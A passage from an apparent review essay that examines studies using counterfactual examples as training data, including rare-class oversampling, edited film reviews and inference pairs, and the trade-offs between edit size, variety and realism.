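The poor results with logistic regression fit this explanation too. Every synthetic wine is an ordinary wine with one or two values copied from a small stock. A random forest can learn to detect those particular values, and k-nearest neighbours can find other synthetic wines made from the same pair. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so it can't pick out one value in the middle of a range. Temraz and Keane suggest instead that their method depends on a clear boundary between the classes and that some classifiers may handle a noisy boundary better than others.

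The results on the two poker datasets are even harder to accept. In one, the common class is the flush (five cards of one suit) and the rare class is the straight flush (five consecutive cards of one suit). The method pairs a flush of 5, 6, 7, 8 and king with the straight flush 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, because only the last card differs. Copying that 9 into a flush of 2, 4, 7, jack and queen gives 2, 4, 7, jack and 9, which the method labels a straight flush although it is still an ordinary flush. Most of the synthetic hands would be mislabelled in this way, yet the random forest's AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.989. Such hands could hardly teach a model to recognise real straight flushes, but they could easily teach it to recognise other synthetic hands made the same way.

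The other poker dataset compares full houses with straight flushes. A full house has only two ranks and at most two cards of any suit, so it differs from every straight flush in at least three ranks and three suits. No pair can meet the two-feature limit, so the method should have added nothing. It apparently added nothing to two of the abalone datasets, where all four classifiers scored the same with and without augmentation. But the scores on the full-house dataset changed, and the neural network's fell from 1.000 to 0.922. The program must have differed from the published description, perhaps by treating more values as equal.

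None of this proves that the method fails. It means that the 25-dataset comparison can't show how well it works on real cases.

### Two more tests on rare classes

*Resolving Multi-Class Imbalance using Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2025) extended the method to data with more than two classes. The paper cites a December 2022 comment by F. Mantiuk and L. Kurth on Temraz and Keane's paper, but only as a source for the method, and mentions no criticism in it.

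Their test is better designed because they set aside a fifth of the data before augmenting the rest. They averaged F1 over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Random forest, average F1 | No augmentation | SMOTE | Extended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Abalone age | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| White wine quality | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

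These gains are large, and k-nearest neighbours and a neural network also improved on all three datasets. The gains are the best evidence that leakage doesn't explain everything, although Nguyen and colleagues report only one split of each dataset.

It is less clear that the gains come from counterfactuals. The procedure as written starts with a case that already belongs to the rare class, replaces a few of its values, and keeps the new case if a classifier still assigns it to that class. Because the class stays the same, this is closer to making variations of rare cases than to making counterfactuals.

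Qureshi, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Class Imbalance via Counterfactual Generation in Medical Datasets*, used a method closer to ordinary explanation. They trained a support vector machine, took the common-class cases nearest its boundary and altered them at random until the prediction flipped. They then added the altered cases to the rare class, so the labels came from the model. On breast cancer data, a decision tree's F1 for the rarer class rose from 0.92 to 0.93. On recordings of brain activity used to predict whether someone's eyes were open, a random forest's rose from 0.91 to 0.94. The method's results didn't differ significantly from those of Borderline-SMOTE, a version of SMOTE that works only near the class boundary.

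Qureshi and colleagues don't make clear whether they balanced the data before splitting it, but their reported accuracies show that they did for the cancer data. They used 30% of the data for testing, which is 171 of the original 569 rows or 215 of the 714 rows after balancing. Their random forest scored 95.8%, which matches 206 correct out of 215, while no whole number out of 171 gives that percentage. The accuracies of their other three classifiers also fit 215. About a fifth of the balanced data is synthetic, so about a fifth of the test set was too. SMOTE's scores fit the same test size, so each method's score depended partly on how easy its own synthetic rows were to classify.

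Researchers have also arrived at an explanation method while trying to balance training data. *Counterfactual-based minority oversampling for imbalanced classification* describes changing common cases until they cross into the rare class. According to Temraz and Keane, a 2020 preprint with this title used the same method as Wachter and colleagues without citing them or any other work on explanation.

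### Predicting grass growth in a drought

The test with the clearest separation between training and test data comes from Irish dairy farms. Farmers there need to predict grass growth, but models trained on past years did badly in 2018, which had a cold spring, a summer drought and a cold autumn. In *Augmenting The Weather*, Temraz and Keane (2025) treated this as a problem of rare classes. They defined extreme weather as more than two standard deviations from the historical average, trained on data from 2013 to 2016 and tested on actual data from 2018.

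The example starts with a farm that had plenty of rain and fast-growing grass in one July, and no rain and slow-growing grass in another. The method finds a second farm with a similar wet July, copies its record, and substitutes the first farm's dry weather and slow growth. The weather values are enough to determine whether the new record counts as extreme, so nobody has to judge that. But the model is learning to predict growth, and the method only assumes that the second farm's grass would grow as slowly as the first's.

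They then applied SMOTE to these synthetic records alone to make more. For comparison, they did the same with counterfactuals from DiCE. The table gives the average error of the final model, k-nearest neighbours, for March 2018, in kilograms of dry grass per hectare per day, with different ratios of normal to extreme cases in the training data.

| Augmentation | 163.5 to 1 | 32.7 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
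|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 39.7 |
| SMOTE | 35.2 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Geometric-SMOTE | 29.3 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 37.6 |
| DiCE plus SMOTE | 43.0 | 41.1 | 72.4 | 65.9 |
| Temraz and Keane's method plus SMOTE | 24.9 | 23.9 | 34.8 | 36.8 |

At the most extreme ratio, Temraz and Keane's method cut the error by about a third, while DiCE made it worse. This is the strongest sign in any of these studies that the choice of explanation method matters for training, since both sets of counterfactuals went through the same SMOTE step. Temraz and Keane blame DiCE's "blind" changes, which can produce records unlike any real farm. But DiCE did much better at some other ratios. At 118.9 to 1, its March error was 28.3, compared with 26.4 for Temraz and Keane's method. Temraz and Keane also say the improvements were minimal in a 2022 study by Hasan and Talbert that compared close and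 varied counterfactuals.

The counterfactual method's advantage disappears when extreme cases are common. At a ratio of 1.5 to 1, ordinary SMOTE was slightly better, and at 2 to 1 the counterfactual method did no better than no augmentation. Across all 12 ratios, it beat Geometric-SMOTE, which generates new cases in a region around each rare one, by a statistically significant margin in March but not in July or October. The significant results deserve some caution because the 12 training sets overlap and share the same test months. Geometric-SMOTE's March error was also 31.7, 73.2 and 36.3 at three neighbouring ratios, so a single run can be very misleading.

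More strangely, the errors without augmentation (top row) rose in March, July and October when the training data included more real extreme cases. Between the 163.5 to 1 and 8.5 to 1 ratios, the number of normal cases stayed the same while the number of extreme cases increased from 200 to 3,810. The March error rose from 38.6 to 44.7. If a shortage of extreme cases caused the errors, the 3,610 additional cases should have reduced them. Temraz and Keane's method also did better with 200 real extreme cases than with 3,810.

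So the synthetic records probably weren't just making up for missing data. They may have lowered the model's predictions in general, which would help in months when bad weather slowed grass growth. Temraz and Keane say augmentation had no effect in normal months, which counts against this explanation, but they don't give the figures.

They also didn't test their counterfactuals without SMOTE. They write that earlier work on the same farms suggested that counterfactuals alone don't improve predictions significantly. This is hard to reconcile with the 25-dataset comparison, in which counterfactuals alone seemed to beat every version of SMOTE most of the time. The 2025 paper doesn't cite that comparison.

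### What has to change between the two uses

Temraz and Keane, unusually, say which parts of an explanation method should carry over to training. Keane and Smyth had limited counterfactuals to two changed features because people find small changes easier to understand. Temraz and Keane acknowledge that this reason doesn't apply to a learning algorithm, which can handle a change in five features.

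They keep the limit for a different reason, which is that features often depend on one another, as income does on occupation, and copying many values from one case into another is more likely to break those connections. In pilot runs for an earlier study of grass growth, allowing three, four or five differences didn't significantly improve predictions. However, the worked example in the 2025 study changes three features (rainfall, temperature and year), and the study states no limit. The right number for training is therefore still unknown, even if two happens to work for both purposes.

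Another difference is that an explanation starts with a new case that normally isn't in the training data, such as an applicant the lender has just rejected, while augmentation starts with cases already in it. This augmentation method starts only with cases from the common class that have no close partner in the rare class.

A lender's explanations also usually change the class in the opposite direction from the one its training data needs. Rejected applicants want to know what would get them accepted, so their explanations turn predicted defaulters into predicted repayers. If defaults are rare, the training data needs more defaulters, but adding every explanation the lender sent out would add more repayers, who are already the majority.

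## How close and how varied the examples should be

People who favour using the same method for explanations and training data argue that small changes help both people and learning algorithms, because the differences that matter are easier to find when there are fewer of them. But a small change draws attention to only one or two features, and many outcomes depend on more than that.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate the problem with natural language inference. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the premise. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". Either edit would work as an explanation. But training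 a model only on verb edits doesn't teach it to check the number of children, and may even teach it to ignore the number.

### The experiment that favoured minimal edits

Minimal edits became the norm for training largely because of the film-review experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. They gave each review to two workers and kept one of the rewrites at random. The workers' edits included swapping adjectives, putting sarcastic quotation marks around praise, changing a rating from 3 stars to 8, and writing that a fantastic world was "supposed to be" fantastic. Workers also edited inference examples, changing only the premise or only the hypothesis. In pilot studies, they took about five minutes per review and four per inference sentence. The earlier comparison with Polyjuice assumed two minutes, so it may have underestimated how much work Polyjuice saves.

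The rewritten reviews helped several kinds of model. Kaushik and colleagues trained the support vector machine described earlier and four other models on the same two sets of reviews, then tested all five on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. The rewrites improved accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

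They also deleted the words that workers had edited and trained the models on what was left. Three models got only 58% to 60% of ordinary reviews right, and the other two did no better than guessing. In film reviews, the edited words therefore seem to carry most of the sentiment, and a minimal edit leaves few useful words unchanged.

The inference results were less encouraging. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on different sets of pairs.

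| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 pairs with edited premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 pairs with edited hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

Training BERT on edited premises didn't prepare it for edited hypotheses, or vice versa. Training it on both kinds of edits and the original examples lowered its score by 4.3 points on unedited pairs and raised it by 20 on edited premises. But Kaushik and colleagues tested the inference models only on data from the same source as the training data, and Joshi and He cite a later study that found no improvement on other inference data.

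A single edit also leaves out many alternatives. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed were changed by both. In the longest reviews, the share was about a sixth.

### How a model learns to ignore a useful feature

Joshi and He use a simple mathematical model to show how this can do harm. Besides spurious features, the model has robust features, whose relationship with the label still holds in new data. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature equals its strength multiplied by y, plus random noise with a variance of 1.

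Suppose the verb has a strength of 0.6, the number word 0.8 and a spurious feature 1. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict y. With unlimited original data, the best weight for each feature is its strength divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared strengths. That sum is 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2, so each strength is divided by 3. The verb gets a weight of 0.20, the number word 0.27 and the spurious feature 0.33, the largest of the three. An ideal model would leave out the spurious feature and use weights of 0.30 for the verb and 0.40 for the number word.

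A counterfactual in this model shifts a feature by twice its strength, to where the opposite class normally lies, and flips the label. Every unchanged feature loses its association with the label, as "horror" did when workers rewrote the reviews. But if workers edit only verbs, the number word also stays unchanged, so the model discards it along with the spurious feature.

The table shows the effect of adding one counterfactual per original. The error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions when the spurious feature carries no information about the label. Joshi and He don't consider the mixture in the last row, but it follows from the same equations.

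| What the edits change | Size of edit | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on spurious feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (originals only) | None | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Verb and number together | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb only | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Number only | 1.6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Verb in half, number in half | 1.2 or 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

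Training on examples that edit only the verb, the smallest change, makes the model worse than no augmentation. Mixing verb edits with number edits removes most of the error, even though the individual edits are no larger. So a training set can consist of small edits as long as they don't all change the same thing.

Let m be the squared strength of the edited feature, where the squared strengths of all the robust features add up to 1. The error is (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) after augmentation and 1/6 with the originals alone, so augmentation increases the error when m is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.767, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features, which are correlated because both depend on the label.

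The threshold also depends on how misleading the spurious feature becomes. If the feature predicted the wrong label in the test as strongly as it predicted the right one in training, training on the originals alone would give an error of 0.39. Even editing only the verb would then reduce the error.

### Training on one kind of edit

To see whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset into types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones of a single type, then tested it on every type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives averages over five samples of the data.

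| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Word swaps | 81.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Insertions | 71.1% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

The results for insertions fit the theory. Training on them raised accuracy on other insertions by almost 8 points but lowered it on four of the five other types. The drop on negation was 9 points, although that test had only 80 examples. Training on word swaps or phrase replacements raised accuracy on every test. In Joshi and He's main results, which used a single sample, training on word swaps had lowered accuracy on all five other types. Narrow edits therefore do harm in the case of insertions,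 but the harm is less general than those earlier results suggested.

Narrow edits also do less harm when they are part of a larger dataset. In the mathematical model, if edits make up a tenth of the data, an unedited feature keeps 80% of its association with the label. Joshi and He tried this proportion with 7,000 pairs. Averaged over all types of edit, accuracy was 72.9% to 73.4% for the three edited training sets, compared with 71.4% for ordinary pairs.

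They tested variety more directly by keeping the total at 1,400 pairs and adding one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions alone. Accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset from a different source, rose as more types were added. But insertions were the only type in the table that clearly did harm, so some of the improvement may have come from using fewer insertions.

Edited pairs of the usual kind beat the same number of ordinary pairs on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that additional ordinary pairs keep introducing new robust features, while additional edits tend to repeat the old ones. The advantage also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edited pairs and 59.7% with ordinary ones, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited pairs and 73.8% with ordinary ones.

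Repetitive edits can even strengthen a shortcut. In the original pairs, a hypothesis containing "no" or "not" was already likely to be a contradiction, and the edits made this pattern stronger. When Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that break the pattern, accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training with edits.

### Recovering what the edits leave out

One response is to keep the minimal edits and change how the model learns from them. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, use the term "myopia" for a model's tendency to look only at the features that people edited. They measure how closely a trained classifier's weights point in the same direction as the ideal classifier's, with 1 as a perfect match:

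cos θ = 1/√(1 + |Φᵤ|²/|Φₑ|²)

Φₑ stands for the ideal weights on the edited features and Φᵤ for those on the unedited ones. With the strengths from the earlier example, editing only the verb gives 0.60 and editing only the number gives 0.80, compared with 0.71 for training on the originals alone. Under Joshi and He's assumptions, the break-even point is again m = 1/2.

Fan and colleagues use the formula to explain why minimal edits help more with sentiment than with inference. A review's sentiment depends on relatively few features, so an edit is likely to cover most of them, but whether one sentence follows from another can depend on many more.

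Their remedy adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One treats the originals and the edited sentences as two environments and penalises the model unless the same classifier works as well as possible in both. The other divides the model's internal representation of each sentence into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't, and penalises any difference in the second part between an original and its edited version.

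With human edits, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% on reviews from other sources, and from 71.0% to 72.7% on MNLI. The largest gain, 5.9 points, came with automatically edited reviews. The penalties also improved predictions on sentences whose structure matters. For example, one review began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". After ordinary training, the model classified this as positive with 99% confidence. After training with edits, its prediction leaned negative, and adding the penalties made it positive again.

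Fan and colleagues' theory doesn't explain these gains very well. In the mathematical model, the number word indicates one label in the originals and the opposite label in the verb edits, as the spurious feature does. A penalty that favours features indicating the same label in both environments would therefore exclude the number word along with the spurious feature. The MNLI results are also modest. Even the improved 72.7% is below the 73.8% that Joshi and He reported for RoBERTa trained on ordinary pairs, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

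### Allowing larger edits

Another response is to stop requiring minimal edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generate sentences that keep the subject of the original but can change much of the wording:

1. A program picks out the concepts in the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and leaves out words that express an opinion.
2. A version of GPT-2 trained only on sentences with the opposite sentiment writes a new sentence.
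3. A search procedure steers the writing towards sentences that contain the chosen concepts.

One version keeps only the first word of the original, while a closer version keeps the longest opening that a classifier labels neutral. For example, one reviewer had rented a Dreamcast to play a game and couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. The closer version keeps the rental story but ends with "i can't recommend it". An automatic method that swaps words for antonyms changed only "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", so the review stayed positive.

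Howard and colleagues compared several sources of counterfactuals using 8,173 training sentences in total, 2,203 of them counterfactuals. Edit distance measures how much a counterfactual differs from its original.

| Source of counterfactuals | Edit distance | IMDb contrast sets | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.9% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Removing or replacing key words | 8 | 86.7% | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
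| Swapping in antonyms | 13 | 89.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Minimal edits by people | 20 | 92.8% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |
| Larger edits, neutral opening kept | 48 | 90.0% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Larger edits, first word kept | 89 | 88.2% | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |

The larger edits did better than both automatic methods on the three tests from other sources. But minimal edits by people did as well as the larger edits on Amazon reviews and better on tweets, so small size alone doesn't seem to be the problem. The automatic small edits were also less fluent and changed the sentiment less often. Even with the closer of the two new versions, only about half of the 50 sentences that Howard and colleagues checked had really changed sentiment. Larger edits may help partly because they are more likely to flip the sentiment. Wang and colleagues also found this trade-off when flipping language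 models' predictions.

The larger edits were less varied than the automatic minimal edits by the study's own measure, the share of two-word sequences in the generated text that are distinct. They scored 0.45 and 0.38, compared with 0.56 and 0.58. This measure can count clumsy word combinations as variety, so it may underrate the new method. Still, the accuracy gains aren't good evidence that variety helps, because variety, fluency, edit size and the share of correct labels all changed at once.

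A further test by Howard and colleagues isolates edit size better. They used their generator to write several candidates for each original, then trained one classifier on the candidates most similar to the original and another on the least similar.

| Candidates used | IMDb test | IMDb contrast sets | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the original | 92.5% | 88.4% | 77.0% | 95.0% | 91.5% |
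| Most similar to the original | 92.2% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 94.9% | 92.0% |

The closer candidates did slightly better on contrast sets, tweets and Amazon reviews. Text written without the required concepts, which had little to do with the original, did worse than the counterfactuals on nearly every test. Howard and colleagues conclude that the best degree of similarity is between a minimal edit and a new sentence. Their results are good evidence that examples can be too different from the original, but weaker evidence that they can be too similar, because even the most similar candidates were much further from the originals than minimal edits are, and the comparison with minimal edits involved different generators.

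Minimal edits remain in use. *RePair* (2026) describes a way to train search systems by correcting results they wrongly retrieved. A model makes each result match the query by changing only the attribute that caused the mistake.

### Varied for one person or across a dataset

Research on explanations and research on training often use "diversity" to mean different things. In explanation research, it usually means giving one person several different alternatives. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes it in terms of generating several counterfactuals for one input. Training depends more on whether the counterfactuals in the whole dataset cover the features that determine the label.

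A set of explanations can give each person varied options without being varied as a dataset, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a lender tells each of 100 rejected applicants that they could earn more, owe less or ask for a smaller loan. Each applicant has three different options, but the 300 counterfactuals contain only three kinds of change. If the lender instead gave each applicant one suggestion, chosen from 20 kinds of change, the dataset would cover more features but each applicant would have only one option.

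Joshi and He's experiments with types of edit are about coverage, and so is Polyjuice's selection of varied examples for labelling. Mothilal and colleagues found that a diversity term made little difference, but that finding concerns alternatives for one input, so it doesn't contradict the argument for broader coverage.

In *Data Augmentation using Counterfactuals*, a follow-up to their earlier experiment, Mehedi Hasan and Talbert (2022) compared counterfactuals generated for closeness with others generated for diversity, using the same census data and several simulated shortages. Temraz and Keane describe the improvements as minimal, which gives little reason to prefer either kind. Diversity here too seems to mean variety among the alternatives for one person. If the study used DiCE again, its diversity setting would have spread out each person's alternatives without ensuring that the dataset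 covered more features.

*Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) added zero, one or four counterfactuals for each training example in an artificial dataset. With 50 original examples, the counterfactuals improved the classifier, but the benefit tailed off as their number grew. The paper suggests that the four counterfactuals for each example may have been too similar. That is plausible, but extra data of any kind usually helps less as a dataset grows.

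A set of counterfactuals can cover many features even if each one changes only a few. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) describes explanations for tabular data that change at most two features each, and measures diversity as the share of features changed across the set. The counterfactuals changed more than 80% of the features in the abalone data and 45% to 50% in three other datasets, about three times as many as with a simpler method. The study didn't use them for training, but a set like this would meet the requirements for closeness and variety, provided that the labels were correct.

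An entirely new image or sentence can add a case that the dataset lacks, but unlike a counterfactual, it has no near-identical partner with the opposite label from which the model could learn which feature made the difference. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) studies both counterfactuals of real medical images and entirely new images from the same generative model as additions to training data. It cites earlier work in which adding new images improved classifiers' performance. In Howard and colleagues' work on film reviews, though, sentences with little connection to an original did worse than counterfactuals.

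## How realistic the examples should be

Changing only one feature can produce an impossible record. For example, a lender's model might reject a 22-year-old who has worked for two years but accept a 22-year-old who has worked for 30. Researchers usually call a counterfactual plausible if it is likely under the real data. The word can also mean that a person would find it believable, or that the applicant could achieve it.

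A counterfactual can be likely under the data, believable or achievable without being all three. Suppose a 60-year-old applicant would get the loan if they were 40. This counterfactual is likely and believable because it describes an ordinary borrower, but the applicant can't get younger. An income of £30,412 is believable and may be achievable, but it is unlikely under the data if the lender rounds every income to the nearest thousand.

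Achievability makes no difference to a learning algorithm, so the record of the 40-year-old is a good training example if its label is correct. Likelihood does matter, but it should be judged against the inputs the model will receive in use, which may differ from its training data. In the blond-hair example described earlier, pictures of blond men were unlikely under the training data, but the classifier needed them. A generator that sticks to what is likely in the training data can therefore preserve the spurious link that augmentation is supposed to break.

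### Learning to feed aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected people to learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. In their online game, players start with a pack of ten aliens and choose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them. The pack grows or shrinks depending on the diet. Growth depends on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The players don't know this rule.

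Players fed the aliens 12 times. After every second feeding, they saw their last two choices next to diets that would have worked better. One group saw the closest better diet of any kind, while the other saw only diets from the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues counted as plausible. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for rushing, failing attention checks or giving repetitive answers, leaving 40 in the "closest" group and 34 in the "plausible" group.

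The "closest" group had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. This measure exaggerates small differences in skill, because each feeding multiplies the existing pack. Ten aliens that grow by 20% every round become 89 after 12 rounds, while ten that grow by 10% become 31. The groups didn't differ significantly in how quickly they decided, how useful they found the explanations, or how well they could say which plants mattered, although the "plausible" group scored slightly higher on the last of these (3.2 out of 5, against 2.9).

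Kuhl and colleagues suggest that beginners didn't know which diets were normal, so likelihood meant nothing to them, while smaller differences may have been easier to take in. The design of their dataset suggests a simpler explanation. The full dataset contained every possible diet equally often, and they trained the model on one row in 300. If they drew those rows at random, the "plausible" diets were no more typical than the diets they left out, just further from what the player had chosen. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that closeness helps beginners, but weak evidence about whether realism does.

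### Redrawing misread digits

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney and colleagues (2022) had computer science students make counterfactuals. The students saw handwritten digits that an image classifier had misread, such as a 5 it had taken for a 3, and had to edit each image "to help the program correctly label the image". In the main study, 42 students each edited 50 digits. In a pilot, five people each edited 30 rough sketches of things like helicopters and pizzas.

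On the digits, the students made larger changes than three of the four automatic methods, including one based on the search by Wachter and colleagues. The exception was Revise, which redraws the image with a generative model. Half the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. They changed less than the others, but still more than the methods that aim for minimal edits. The students' images were also closer to typical members of the correct class. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the automatic methods made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels, as an adversarial attack does.

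Delaney and colleagues conclude from participants' drawings that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the other class. But the participants never chose between a minimal edit and a more typical image, and they didn't have to learn from either, so the counterfactuals they drew may not be the ones they would find most helpful to see.

Differences between the tasks could easily account for the different results. The players knew nothing about the aliens' diet and needed a better next move, so a diet close to their last one showed them what to adjust. The students already knew what a 5 looks like, and anyone asked to help a program recognise one will probably write it clearly. The material matters too, because anyone can understand adding one more leaf, whereas a few altered pixels mean nothing to most people. The students were also correcting a badly written digit that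 was already a 5, so only the program's prediction had to change.

There is little other evidence to settle the matter. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which fewer than a third of papers on counterfactual explanations reported any test on people, and only 7% compared one method with another. They complain that most claims of plausibility rest on intuition. Some of the existing tests are tiny. By their reading, the winning method's result in one study of experts came from two participants who saw five images each.

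### What realism costs

Even if people want explanations that are both close and realistic, a method may have to give up some of one to get the other. Brughmans and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, measured this trade-off on ten tables of data. Their method, short for Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations, works like this:

1. Find the most similar real case that belongs to the other class and that the model classifies correctly.
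2. List the features on which it differs from the original.
3. Try copying each of those features into the original, and keep the copy that earns the highest reward.
4. Repeat until the prediction flips.

The search can't fail, because copying every feature produces the real case. The reward determines what kind of counterfactual the search produces. The sparsity version picks the feature that moves the model's score furthest towards the other class, while the proximity version picks the one that moves it furthest per unit of distance added. Suppose copying "homeowner" moves the score by 0.8 and adds 1 to the distance, while copying the income moves it by 0.6 and adds 0.3. The sparsity version copies "homeowner". The proximity version copies the income, which moves the score by 2 per unit of distance, compared with 0.8 for "homeowner".

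The plausibility version uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress real records and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual records badly, so copies that reduce its error get a higher reward. A fourth version makes no copies and returns the real case unchanged.

The table shows the results for a neural network. The first three columns are average ranks among eight methods, where 1 is best. The last column shows how often the counterfactual also worked on a second model trained on the same data, which matters to an applicant who reapplies after the lender has replaced its model.

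| Version of NICE | Proximity | Sparsity | Closeness to real cases | Works on a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real case, unchanged | 6.35 | 6.51 | 2.21 | 86.4% |
| Plausibility | 4.31 | 4.25 | 3.63 | 67.0% |
| Proximity | 2.28 | 2.89 | 4.90 | 56.3% |
| Sparsity | 2.59 | 2.24 | 4.87 | 54.5% |

Counterfactuals that are close to the original record (proximity) also tend to change few features (sparsity), and both properties reduce realism. Mixing two real people's records can produce one less realistic than either, such as a 22-year-old with the work history of a 55-year-old. Agreement between models also matters for training, because the flipped label is in doubt if two models disagree about a record.

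Brughmans, Leyman and Martens extended the comparison to 40 datasets in a 2022 revision and found the same trade-off. But their results for DiCE, a method they added, complicate the link between realism and robustness. When the first model was a random forest, DiCE's counterfactuals worked on the second model 76.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for NICE's plausibility version, even though DiCE ranked last of ten methods for closeness to real cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DiCE found a counterfactual for only 63% of the inputs and the ranking puts every failure in last place.

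The two uses differ most in the top row of the table. A real case with the opposite outcome is as plausible as an explanation can be, and its label is as reliable as the data. But NICE takes that case from the training data, so adding it would only duplicate an existing row, and a training example has to differ from the existing data to be worth adding.

### What an unlikely example does to a learner

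Unlikely examples harm some kinds of model more than others. Suppose again that people repay if their score, which is their income minus their debt, is at least 20. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has stored two applicants, one with a score of 8 who defaulted and one with a score of 40 who repaid. Its decision boundary is halfway between them, at 24, so it wrongly rejects people with scores from 20 to 24.

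A record with a score of 28 and the correct label, "repaid", moves the line to 18. The classifier now wrongly approves people between 18 and 20, which is a smaller error. With the label "defaulted", the same record moves the line to 34, and the classifier wrongly rejects everyone from 20 to 34. One record has this much influence because there are no others near it. Adding an example there can help a lot, but a wrong label does more damage than it would among many other records.

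An added record with an absurd score of 500 would be the nearest example only for applicants with scores above 270. No applicant scores that high, so the record has no effect, whatever its label, unless someone rescales the features afterwards. NICE's distance measure, for example, divides each numerical difference by the feature's range. If real scores run from 0 to 60, including a score of 500 in the range makes every difference in score count for about an eighth as much, relative to the other features.

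A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so a distant record can change its predictions for ordinary applicants. A straight line fitted by least squares is a simpler model with the same property. Fitted to the two original applicants, it also puts the cut-off at 24. Adding the record at 500 with the label "defaulted" makes the line slope downwards, so the model treats higher scores as worse. Even with the correct label, the record moves the cut-off from 24 to 38, because the line flattens to pass near the distant point.

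Classifiers normally use a loss that almost ignores examples they already get right with confidence, so an odd record is largely harmless if its label is correct, but not if its label is wrong. A larger network can also fit an odd record without changing its predictions much elsewhere. Many odd records of the same kind are a bigger risk. If a generator keeps producing 22-year-olds with 30 years of work, all labelled "repaid", a network can learn to recognise that combination, which will never help it with a real applicant. Temraz and Keane blamed unrealistic records for DiCE's poor results on grass growth. Such records are less of a problem when they don't carry the target label, as in the methods that train a model to give plausible explanations.

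In a small direct test, Delaney and colleagues trained nearest-neighbour classifiers only on counterfactuals, then tested them on ordinary images. Each score is the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on well-chosen typical images instead. For the digits, training on 50 typical images gave an accuracy of 75.57%, so a score of 50 means an accuracy of about 38%.

| Source of the counterfactuals | Digits | Sketches |
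|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| CEM (small edits, kept realistic by an autoencoder) | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| VLK (also pulled towards typical members of the class) | 49.3 | 45.9 |
| Revise (redrawn by a generative model) | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| People | 50.1 | 56.0 |

Every image belonged to the class on its label, so wrong labels can't explain the differences. More typical images made better training data here. Part of the human advantage may come from averaging, though, because Delaney and colleagues combined everyone's edits of an image into one, which would smooth out individual oddities. The classifiers also had no other training data, and a typical 5 is valuable to a model trained on only a handful of digits but adds little to a training set of thousands.

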